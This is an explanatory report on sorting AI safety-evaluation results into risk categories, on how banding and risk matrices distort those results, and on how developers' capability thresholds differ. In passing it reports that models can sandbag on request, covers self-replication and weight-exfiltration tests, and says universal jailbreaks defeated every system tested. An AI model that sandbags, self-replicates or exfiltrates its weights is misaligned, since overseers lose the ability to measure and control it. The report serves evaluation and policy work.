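# Sorting AI safety-evaluation results into common risk categories: sources of error and ways the categories mislead

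## What is being sorted, and into which categories

AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers test advanced AI models for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's computers. An evaluation result is the outcome of one such test of one model under stated conditions. Results come in many forms and few people have time to read them all, so regulators, researchers and journalists sort them into a handful of shared risk categories, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, and loss of control. The category often comes with a level, so a reader can learn that a model is rated "High" in cyber without seeing any of the tests.

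### Five kinds of result

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has clear examples of most kinds of result. The institute (AISI) is a government body that has studied more than 30 leading AI systems. The report's figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they are useful as examples but don't show what the newest models can do.

The simplest kind of evaluation is the question-and-answer benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Human experts who took the test scored 38%. The best models of 2025 beat that score by about 60%, which means they got roughly 61%. Both figures describe the same result, but "60% better than the experts" sounds much more alarming than "61% correct".

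In an agent task, the model has to do something, usually with software tools and over many steps. AISI built a cyber range, a network of computers that imitates the target of an attack, and placed nine "flags" (snippets of text) along the attacker's route. The result is how often a model captures each flag. Models increasingly captured the easiest of the first three flags, but their success rates on the other two stayed low.

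A human uplift trial compares people who work with the model to people who work without it, and the difference between the groups is the uplift. AISI had non-experts write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate increases by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would put the model group at 54%, or 2.7 times the rate. The result also depends on who takes part. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points to a RAND study of biological attack planning in which participants' own expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model.

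Expert red-teaming puts specialists in the attacker's role, though CSET notes that people now use "red-teaming" for several different exercises. AISI's red-teamers tried to get two systems, released six months apart, to answer biological misuse requests that both were trained to refuse. They broke the older system in 10 minutes with a publicly known trick, while the newer one took more than seven hours and an attack they had to invent. The result could be recorded as hours of expert effort or just as "broken", which would make the two systems look identical.

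The remaining kind is a decision, not a measurement. Many developers have written policies that set a threshold, a level of capability at which new safeguards are required, and someone at the company has to decide whether a model has reached it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among the large developers, describes a typical route to that decision. The developer first compares the new model with an older one that it already considers safe. If that doesn't settle the matter, it checks whether the model still lacks some skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as coaching a novice through laboratory work. If no bottleneck remains, the developer simulates a large part of an attack, with and without the model.

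Even then the answer may be hedged. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, cites three decisions from 2025 in which the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think each concluded, as a precaution, that the model may have reached a biological risk threshold. Someone entering these conclusions in a table could easily leave out the "may".

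The results under a single biological risk heading can therefore include a percentage, an odds ratio, a number of hours and a cautious yes. All of these are indirect measures, because evaluators don't carry out biological attacks to test a model. As CSET explains, they can only measure steps toward an attack, such as whether the model supplies the relevant information or shortens the planning.

### The four categories of the EU Code

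Several lists of risk categories are in use, and the most convenient common reference comes from the EU. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code sets out one way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says the code was published on 10 July 2025 and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the part on safety and security. CSET suggested at the time that this part may indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide.

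The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that signatories must always assess, whatever else they find:

- CBRN: a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to obtain or much more harmful.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
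- Loss of control: humans lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably.
- Harmful manipulation: a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Other lists don't line up with this one. AISI reports under six headings: cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy skills, loss of control, societal impacts, and safeguards, which are a defence rather than a risk. Comparing results across the two lists requires a crosswalk, a table or rule that matches the items in one to the items in the other. Even identical labels can cover different things. METR based its template on the Code and kept the heading CBRN, but the level it defines there covers only chemical and biological weapons. METR leaves out radiological weapons because they would probably kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the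 materials are very hard to get.

Autonomous replication, meaning that a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help, has no category of its own in the Code. The Code lists self-replication among the things from which loss of control may emerge, but in the same chapter, its rules on reporting serious incidents count a model's removal of its own weights (the files that make up the model) as a cybersecurity breach. A model that copied its weights to a rented server without authorization and ran them there would therefore fall under loss of control in the list of risks and under cyber in the incident rules. AISI reports self-replication under both autonomy skills and loss of control.

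Loss of control is the least clearly defined of the four categories. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) observes that California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, and the EU Code both use the category, but that neither defines it completely enough to guide consistent oversight. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* likewise says that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what the term means. The Code's definition describes an end state but doesn't specify which behaviour in which test counts as a step towards it, so reasonable testers can disagree.

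### Capability, propensity and residual risk

Replication is also an example of one heading covering different kinds of results. AISI's tests include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Across 11 such tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. But AISI had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously. The 60% measures capability, what a model can do when a tester makes it try, while the absence of spontaneous attempts is evidence about propensity, what a model tends to do. An entry that reads "self-replication: 60%" could easily lead a reader to think that models try to escape more often than not.

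For misuse, propensity mostly means whether the model refuses. A model that scores zero on a test about dangerous pathogens may not know the answers, may know them and refuse to give them, or may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to, but had not caught one doing so unprompted. Because the score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, the Frontier Model Forum wants testers to separate the limits of a model's ability from its refusals, and the Code calls for enough staff and engineering time to spot refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

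Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) that limit what users can get out of a model. It depends on the model's capability and propensity, how hard an attacker has to work, and who has access. AISI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system it had tested. Using one, the testers got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. This suggests that safeguards delay attackers and keep out the less skilled, but a strong refusal record on ordinary requests is weak evidence that a model can withstand a determined expert. AISI notes that when anyone can download a model's weights, users can easily remove the refusals and turn off the filters, so the residual risk is much closer to the risk implied by raw capability.

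The European Commission's Code requires each developer to define risk tiers in terms of capability, and lets it add propensities or estimates of risk. Two developers can therefore both comply while one tier describes what a model could do and the other describes what a user could actually get from it. The two tiers look comparable when both are listed under "CBRN", but comparing them requires more information than the label gives.

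### Who sorts, and for what

Developers sort the results first, since they decide which tests to run for which risk, and regulators sort them next. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Later that month it sent providers its first formal requests for information, on subjects including safety and independent evaluations. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Seeing how other providers handled the same risk helps a regulator judge whether a given provider has met its duties.

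Safety-evaluation results are hard to sort into common risk categories. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that biological evaluations are difficult to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The Code allows such differences by letting a provider express its estimate of a risk as a word such as "moderate" or "critical", as a grid of likelihood against impact, or as a range of probabilities set against a range of damage in euros.

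Public institutes sort results to follow trends and warn governments, and some also run their own tests. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026 and already had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*. Rating projects turn test results and company documents into grades so that outsiders can quickly compare models or developers. The press uses the coarsest categories because it has the least space. The same newspaper report describes Mythos 5 as a model that has raised concerns over its hacking capabilities, which is adequate for a news item but leaves out how severe the hacking might be.

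### The five steps of sorting

Whoever does it, the work comes down to five steps. Take someone who wants a single CBRN grade for one model.

1. Choose the results. The sorter decides which tests count, say a biology benchmark, an uplift trial and a red-teaming exercise. If developers publish mainly the reassuring tests, or the cheap ones, the grade reflects their choice of what to publish as much as it reflects the model.
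2. Assign each result to a category. The red-teaming exercise could go under CBRN, because the attackers asked about biology, or under a separate heading for safeguards. Two careful people may file the same result differently, or may both file it under a risk that the test doesn't measure.
3. Convert the results to a common scale. A percentage, an odds ratio and a number of hours each become, for instance, a score from 0 to 100. Equal scores then suggest equal danger even where the tests differ in difficulty or measure different things.
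4. Cut the scale into bands. Everything from 60 up to 80 might become "High". Models at 61 and 79 now look the same, while models at 59 and 61 look different.
5. Combine the bands. The sorter turns three bands into one grade by averaging them, taking the worst or using judgement. An average can bury one alarming result under several mild ones, and taking the worst lets a single faulty test set the grade.

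The steps often happen more than once. Before a developer announces that a model has reached a threshold, its staff have picked the tests, weighed them against each other and set a cutoff. A regulator or journalist who uses that announcement to compare five companies starts again by choosing results, but these results are now the developers' verdicts. Any mistake a developer made carries over into the comparison, and nobody using the verdict can find it without the underlying scores.

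## Statistical theory: what is lost when scores become bands

Statisticians studied the last two of these steps, cutting a scale into bands and combining the bands, long before anyone tested an AI model for dangerous abilities. Most of their examples come from psychology, medicine and industrial safety, but the same arithmetic applies to any scores.

### Cutting a score in two

The simplest kind of banding is dichotomisation, which replaces a continuous score with one of two labels, such as Low and High. Suppose four AI models score 35, 58, 62 and 85, and the cut is at 60. The labels make the 4-point gap between 58 and 62 look as large as the 50-point gap between 35 and 85, and they hide the 23-point gap between 35 and 58. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) makes the same point about psychologists, who often split the people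 they test into high and low groups at the median.

The lost information matters once somebody wants to relate the labels to anything else. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether models with higher biology scores also give novices more help in uplift trials. The usual measure is the correlation, which is 0 when there is no linear relation and 1 when there is a perfect positive one. If both quantities follow a bell curve and the regulator cuts one of them in two, the correlation shrinks by the factor

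d = h / √(pq)

where p and q are the shares of cases above and below the cut, and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut. For a cut in the middle, p and q are 0.5, h is 0.399 and d is 0.798, so a correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.32. MacCallum and colleagues worked out the practical cost for a study of 50 cases. The chance of detecting the relation drops from 84% to 63%, and a study with uncut scores would have needed only 32 cases to do as well. Cutting at the median is therefore like throwing away 36% of the data.

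The loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle, and picking out a few unusually capable models requires a cut far from the middle. With one model in ten above the cut, the formula gives a d of about 0.58, and the correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.23. Cutting both quantities loses more than cutting one. In a simulated sample of 50, cutting one lowered the correlation from 0.30 to 0.21, and cutting both lowered it to 0.06.

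Banding can also create relations that aren't there. MacCallum and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on only one of two correlated variables. When they split both variables at the median, the irrelevant one appeared to have a statistically significant effect of its own. Reducing the relevant variable to High or Low discards information that helps predict the outcome, and the correlated variable contains some of that information. If general ability drove uplift and coding skill was only correlated with it, a table of bands could make coding skill look like a separate cause.

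A closely related problem, which medical statisticians call residual confounding, arises when a researcher adjusts for a band but not for the differences inside it. Limiting a comparison of two developers' safeguards to models rated High in capability would not make it fair if one developer's models were all at the top of the band. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) lists residual confounding among the drawbacks of dichotomizing and warns that choosing an "optimal" cut from the data causes serious bias. A rater who tried several cuts and kept the one that best separated models with incidents from models without them would overstate how well the band predicts incidents.

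There is still a case for cutting scores into bands when someone has to make a yes-or-no decision. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that labels such as "hypertensive" are helpful in clinical practice. A doctor has to treat the patient or not, and a developer has to turn on extra safeguards or not. For analysis, Streiner (2002), in *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, allows dichotomisation only when a variable is highly skewed or its relation to another variable is nonlinear. MacCallum and colleagues don't accept even those cases, because a researcher can transform a skewed variable or fit a curve. This disagreement has little bearing on publication, because a developer can use a cut to make its decision and still publish the score.

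### Near the cut, chance picks the label

The argument so far treats each score as exact, but a test contains only a sample of the questions that its authors could have asked. Take a 50-question test on which 60%, or 30 correct answers, earns the label High. Suppose a model would get 57% of all such questions right, so that it belongs just below the cut. (These numbers are invented.) If the questions are independent draws from the same pool, the number of correct answers X follows a binomial distribution, and

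P(X ≥ 30) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.57^k × 0.43^(50−k), for k = 30 to 50, ≈ 0.39

The model receives the wrong label about 39% of the time. Its expected score is 28.5 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so it can easily reach 30 by chance.

If two laboratories each tested this model with their own 50 questions, they would give it opposite labels about 48% of the time (2 × 0.39 × 0.61). A reader could easily mistake the difference for a real disagreement about the model. If the tests were six months apart, it could look like progress or decline.

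Errors are concentrated near the cut. A model with a true rate of 50% lands in the High band about 10% of the time, and one at 45% only about 2% of the time. A longer test reduces errors, but slowly. For the model at 57%, the error rate falls to about 17% with 280 questions, roughly the size of AISI's biology set, and to just under 10% with 500.

Even these figures are optimistic, because real questions are rarely independent. If ten questions depend on the same piece of laboratory knowledge, a model tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong, so its total varies more than the binomial formula implies. The formula also leaves out differences in prompting and tools. A rater can at least publish an interval with the label. For a model that gets 31 of 50 questions right (62%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 74%, so the result is compatible with either band.

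### Likelihood and severity on one grid

Many risk ratings combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The EU Code allows a grid of likelihood against impact, which engineers call a risk matrix. An assessor picks a band for likelihood and a band for severity, and the cell where they meet has a colour or a label such as Medium. The best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008), noted that organisations use matrices for everything from terrorism to highway construction, though little research had rigorously checked whether they improve decisions.

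One of Cox's objections is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the oil-industry journal JPT of a paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, gives an example in which the top severity band starts at $20 million. A loss just over that amount gets the same score as a loss of $50 billion, about the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout. An open-ended top band is especially awkward for catastrophic risks, because the differences that matter most fall within it.

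Cox also objects that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose risk is likelihood times severity, both are measured from 0 to 1, and each scale is cut at 0.5. A risk is rated low if both values are below the cut, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. A risk with likelihood 0.49 and severity 0.49 is then rated low, while one with likelihood 0.51 and severity 0.01 is rated medium, even though the second risk is about 47 times smaller (0.0051 compared with 0.24).

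The same thing can happen on matrices in real use. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other ten pounds once a week. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882C, both arguably belong in the top frequency band, so severity decides the rating, and the one-ounce leak is rated Medium and the ten-pound leak High. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

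On a graph of likelihood against severity, points with the same product of the two lie on a downward-sloping curve, but the cells of a risk matrix have horizontal and vertical sides. The curve therefore cuts through cells, and because each cell has a single colour, no choice of colours can follow the curve exactly.

Cox asked what a matrix would need to be at least minimally reliable. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proofs, sets out three conditions for a matrix with green, yellow and red cells:

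- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell has a larger product than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small rise in likelihood and severity can't take a risk straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: risks with equal products get the same colour, at least where that colour is red or green.

Under weak consistency, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. A curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge slopes down, so some points in the green cell lie above it and some points in the red cell lie below it. Those green points therefore have higher risk than those red ones. A two-by-two grid can't satisfy betweenness. On a three-by-three grid, only one colouring meets all three conditions: the lowest-likelihood row and the lowest-severity column are green, the cell where likelihood and severity are both highest is red, and the rest are yellow.

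Even this best possible matrix can rank a possible catastrophe below a smaller risk. If each scale runs from 0 to 1 and has three equal bands, a 30% chance of the worst outcome on the scale is green. A risk with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.35 is yellow, although its product is about 0.12, compared with 0.30 for the green risk. Cox's conditions keep red apart from green, but they don't guarantee that a yellow risk is larger than a green one.

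### When a matrix does worse than chance

These errors are occasional if likelihood and severity are unrelated. They can become systematic when the two are negatively correlated, so that the worst harms are also the rarest. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out the case Cox used, in which every risk lies on the line

likelihood = z − severity

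When z = 0.75 on the two-by-two grid from before, a risk with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.10 is medium, with a product of 0.065, while a risk with likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35 is low, with a product of 0.14. Every medium risk on this line has a product below 0.125, and every low risk has a product of at least 0.125. Someone who dealt with medium risks before low ones would therefore choose the smaller risk every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. According to Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells risk-management software, Cox expects a matrix to be useful where likelihood and severity rise together.

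Negative correlation between likelihood and severity is realistic. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) describes it as common in terrorism assessments, where the least likely events do the most damage. AI misuse may follow the same pattern, with many small frauds and few attempts at mass killing, though there is almost no data on the frequency of catastrophic misuse to check this against.

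A negative correlation between frequency and severity makes reversal possible but not certain. Vatanpour and colleagues applied a matrix to Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, where the correlation was −0.81. The matrix showed clear range compression, since the low band covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but it still ordered the risks correctly. Their one example from the medium band, the Epstein-Barr virus, had a risk value of 90, while the largest low risk had a value of 3. They got a reversal only by generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but limited in practice for these data. None of the infections reached the high or very high cells, probably because blood services already control the worst ones, so the study provides little evidence about how matrices perform at the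 top of the scale.

### What defenders of matrices reply

Defenders of risk matrices mostly value their usefulness in meetings. Talbot (2018), a writer on risk management, concedes that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings, but argues that matrices promote discussion and help a workshop reach timely results. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* lists a quick view of the most significant issues and easier communication with non-specialists among the advantages. In a later reply to Cox, Talbot objects that the critique examined poorly designed matrices and that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two grid. The objection is fair for the simplest examples, and finer grids do make the errors smaller, but the geometric argument applies to any grid with rectangular cells.

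Better design helps to some extent. Researchers at Cambridge drew a matrix whose scales grow exponentially and whose cells get bigger as the risk increases. According to the Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, people who used it answered only 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly, and the UK adopted the shape for its 2020 National Risk Register. Another option is to stop multiplying scores. One commenter on the post at Eight to Late, who worked on crewed spaceflight, described a programme that defined each of five levels in specific engineering terms and had a risk board gather data on every active risk. This takes more work, but everyone knows what each level means.

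A more basic disagreement is whether likelihood times severity is the right measure of risk. The product treats a thousand separate deaths as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths. Many people would rather prevent the second, and a matrix that ranks rare catastrophes above frequent small harms might look correct to them. Ball and Watt, whose work Vatanpour and colleagues summarise, also hold that risk has more than these two dimensions. These objections weaken the claim that every reversal is a mistake, but the matrix is still unreliable as a measuring tool because its ranking depends on where the cell edges fall, not on a considered view about catastrophes. Range compression is a problem whether or not the product is the right measure.

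The evidence supports using a matrix to start a discussion, but gives little support for treating the colour as the conclusion. JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could find no published scientific study showing that matrices improve risk decisions. Vatanpour and colleagues, who want to keep matrices, also say that the output should only inform a decision, never substitute for one. Regulators and journalists who see only the published colour took no part in the discussion that defenders of matrices value.

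### Averaging Low, Medium and High

Labels such as Low, Medium and High form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of things but not the distances between them. Krisper, following a classification by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, notes that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such a scale. Once the labels have numbers, people do the arithmetic anyway. They wouldn't multiply "high risk" by "moderate impact", but 3 × 2 = 6 looks reasonable even though the 6 has no defined meaning.

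When a CBRN rating averages four banded sub-scores, the ranking of models can depend on which numbers are assigned to the bands. In an invented example, model P is High for biological weapons and Low for chemical, radiological and nuclear, while model Q is Medium for chemical and biological and Low for the other two. If Low, Medium and High are scored 1, 2 and 3, both models average 1.5. If the rater thinks High is far worse than Medium and scores the bands 1, 2 and 10, P averages 3.25 and Q still averages 1.5. If the bands are scored 1, 4 and 5, P averages 2 and Q averages 2.5. All three scorings preserve the order of the bands, but the models tie under the first, P is riskier under the second, and Q is riskier under the third.

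The rule for combining scores matters as much as the numbering. Rozell compares two imaginary bioterrorism agents, each scored from 1 to 6 on three properties such as accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. Agent A scores 3, 3 and 6, and agent B scores 4, 4 and 4. If 3 and 4 count as Medium and 5 and 6 as High, A is worse because it has a High and B doesn't. Averaging the scores makes the agents equal, and multiplying them makes B worse, by 64 to 54 (the article misprints the second figure as 36). Which answer is right depends on how the properties combine in the real world, which the labels don't show. Multiplying makes some sense if an agent needs all three properties to cause an epidemic.

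Averaging the original scores avoids the numbering problem but can still hide an extreme value. Suppose a model scores 20 out of 100 for chemical weapons, 90 for biological, 10 for radiological and 20 for nuclear. Its mean is 35, the same as a model that scores 35 on all four. If means under 40 are rated Low, both models are rated Low for CBRN. But the first model's low nuclear score doesn't make it less useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen. The mean also depends on which sub-domains the rater includes. A rater who followed METR's template and left out radiological and nuclear weapons would get a mean of 55 for the first model.

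The median and the maximum are safer for ordinal labels, because renumbering doesn't change which label they pick. But the median of Low, Low, Low and High is Low, which leaves out the High result. The maximum keeps it, and is usually the better choice for misuse because an attacker needs only one route that works. However, it also raises more false alarms. Suppose a model has a true rate of 50% on each of four separate 50-question tests where the High band starts at 60%. Each test has about a 10% chance of wrongly putting the model in the High band, and the chance that at least one does is about a third. Adding more tests would raise that chance, so a rater who uses the maximum should repeat the test that set the grade before relying on it.

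### Moving the boundary

Someone has to choose the cutoffs between bands, and there is seldom a strong reason to pick 60 over 55. The invented scores below are for sixteen models, four from each of two developers in each of two years.

| Developer and year | Scores | Models rated High, cut at 60 | Models rated High, cut at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, year 1 | 50, 56, 57, 58 | 0 | 3 |
| A, year 2 | 45, 48, 62, 64 | 2 | 2 |
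| B, year 1 | 40, 44, 61, 66 | 2 | 2 |
| B, year 2 | 52, 56, 58, 61 | 1 | 3 |

With the cut at 60, developer A's models appear to be getting more dangerous and developer B's less so, and A has more High models in year 2. With the cut at 55, both trends reverse and B has more High models that year. Developer A's average score barely changed, from 55.25 to 54.75, so either trend for A would mostly reflect where its models' scores fell relative to the cut.

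Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for the same effect in risk matrices by changing the width of the bands. JPT reports that small changes could greatly alter the order of priorities. In their example, though, this didn't happen when higher scores meant worse consequences, and 25 of the 30 papers they surveyed used such ascending scores, so the problem may be less common than the warning suggests. The direction of scoring can itself change a ranking. On five-point scales where 5 is worst, a risk with likelihood 5 and severity 1 has a product of 5, and a risk with 3 and 3 has a product of 9, so the second ranks as worse. If the scales are reversed so that 1 is worst, the products are still 5 (1 × 5) and 9 (3 × 3), but the lower product now marks the greater danger, so the first risk ranks as worse.

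Vague boundaries allow the same shifts without any official change. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 has one class for situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year" and another for those that an average driver meets "once a month or more often". Krisper asks where a situation that occurs six times a year should go. The choice can be expensive, because dropping one safety level can halve the development work, and the people who choose the class may be paying for that work. An AI developer whose own policy ties costly safeguards to a threshold has a similar incentive.

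Fixing the boundary in advance removes the temptation to move it after seeing the results, provided that the boundary is a set score. A boundary such as "the top half of the models tested" shifts with the scores of the other models. A model that scores 70 is in the top half when the others score between 40 and 65, and in the bottom half once most of them score 80. For this reason, MacCallum and colleagues warn that high and low groups from different studies may not be comparable, especially when each study splits its own sample at the median. Raters can check for boundary effects with little effort by repeating the count at a few nearby cuts. A trend that appears at 55, 60 and 65 is unlikely to come from the choice of cut. The trends in the table do not hold when the cut moves from 60 to 55.

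## Where developers draw the lines between categories and levels

The cutoffs in the last table were numbers, so anyone could change them and recount. AI developers mostly write their thresholds in words, such as "meaningful" help or "severe" harm, so someone comparing two developers first has to work out what the words mean. Developers also put different dangers under one heading and revise their definitions, sometimes twice in a few months.

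### A shared outline

The developers' policies have a lot in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the published policies of twelve developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. The main shared component is the capability threshold. Other components deal with securing the model's weights, limiting what users can do with it, and deciding when to stop. The Frontier Model Forum also describes how large developers reach a threshold decision, and many of the developers could recognise the procedure, which starts with a comparison to an older model and ends with a simulated attack.

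If every developer names a danger, describes the ability that would make it severe, tests for that ability and then adds safeguards, a regulator can ask all of them the same questions and compare the answers. But developers agree mainly on procedure, so two policies can follow the same steps while one addresses the risk from a novice with a known pathogen and the other addresses the risk from a team of experts with a new one.

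Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three most detailed policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a replacement was coming, but OpenAI still used the existing levels to classify a model in September. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

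OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels: High capabilities could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capabilities could open unprecedented ones. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels for the most serious threats, and version 3.1 of its framework added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the tracked levels as a trigger for proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk is significant but not yet critical.

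Anthropic numbers its chemical and biological levels CB-1 and CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines both in plain terms. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. The table below restates the main thresholds. The Google DeepMind rows follow version 3.0 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and leave out the newer Tracked levels.

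| Domain | Developer and level | Who acts | How much the model helps | Harm or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Anthropic, CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background | Meaningfully | They make a known weapon |
| | Anthropic, CB-2 | A group short of rare experts | It does the work of those experts | They develop a novel weapon |
| | OpenAI, High | Someone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningfully, compared with the tools of 2021 | They create a known biological or chemical threat |
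| | OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model with laboratory equipment | It enables the expert, or does the whole job | A highly dangerous novel threat, or a regulated or novel agent made without people |
| | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to raise expected harm in set scenarios | Severe harm from any CBRN weapon |
| Cyber | Anthropic | No named level like CB-1 | The card compares test scores with those of earlier models | None specified |
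| | OpenAI, High | Any attacker | It removes a bottleneck, for instance by automating whole attacks | Attacks at larger scale on reasonably well-defended targets |
| | OpenAI, Critical | The model, with nobody guiding each step | It finds unknown flaws and builds working attacks | Break-ins across many well-protected systems |
| | Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift 1 | Not specified | Enough help with high-impact attacks to raise expected harm | Severe harm |
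| Autonomy and AI research | Anthropic, AI R&D | The model, or AI systems and staff together | It can replace all research staff at competitive cost, or AI helps to double the pace of progress | Much faster AI development |
| | OpenAI, High | OpenAI's researchers | As much as a mid-career research engineer assisting each of them | Faster AI development |
| | OpenAI, Critical | The model | It fully automates AI research, or makes a new generation arrive in a fifth of the time | Self-improvement |
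| | Google DeepMind, ML R&D levels | The model, or the developer using it | It speeds progress up substantially, or can replace any AI research team at Google | Much faster AI development |

### Lining up the rows

Comparing the three developers requires matching their levels. The obvious way would be to group CB-1, OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's CBRN uplift 1 as a lower level, and CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical as an upper one.

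For chemical and biological weapons, the lower pairing of CB-1 and High works well because both levels concern a person with basic training and a weapon that already exists. But OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, whereas Amazon's 2025 framework counts only help beyond what publicly available research and tools already provide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of novices could finish a task with 2021 tools, 25% can with today's free tools, and 30% can with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points on OpenAI's baseline and 5 on Amazon's. As public tools improve, a model has to do more to reach Amazon's threshold, while OpenAI's baseline stays fixed at 2021.

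Google DeepMind's level fits less well because it describes the attacker by resources rather than skill. It includes a trained virologist with little money, who isn't a novice, and may leave out a rich amateur who is a novice but has more than medium resources. The two groups overlap a good deal in practice, so this error is small compared with some of the others.

The pairing of the upper levels is weaker. Anthropic's CB-2 covers a model that can do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. OpenAI's Critical level has two clauses, and a model can meet either one. The first covers a model that enables an expert to make something new. A model that supplied one missing idea to a very good scientist might satisfy this clause and still fall well short of replacing the scientist. The second covers a model that runs laboratory equipment and makes a regulated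 agent with no human help. The agent could be an old one, so the model could be Critical without having designed anything novel. Google DeepMind has no second CBRN level in version 3.0, so its cell in the upper row is empty.

The cyber rows have a larger gap. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it has released, and that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card. These comparisons rank the models against Anthropic's earlier ones but don't place them on a scale that OpenAI or Google DeepMind uses. A crosswalk would therefore have to leave Anthropic's cyber cell blank, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for low risk.

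Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's requires a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. One route to OpenAI's Critical level requires a jump between model generations, like the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A company whose research went three times as fast would meet Anthropic's speed requirement but not OpenAI's. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic measures progress in overall AI capabilities and OpenAI measures the time between generations.

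### The word "Critical"

Matching levels by label is less accurate than matching them by definition. Google DeepMind uses "Critical" for CBRN uplift 1, which concerns attackers with low to medium resources and so resembles OpenAI's "High" level more than its "Critical" level. Matching the two "Critical" labels would therefore place Google DeepMind's model one level too high.

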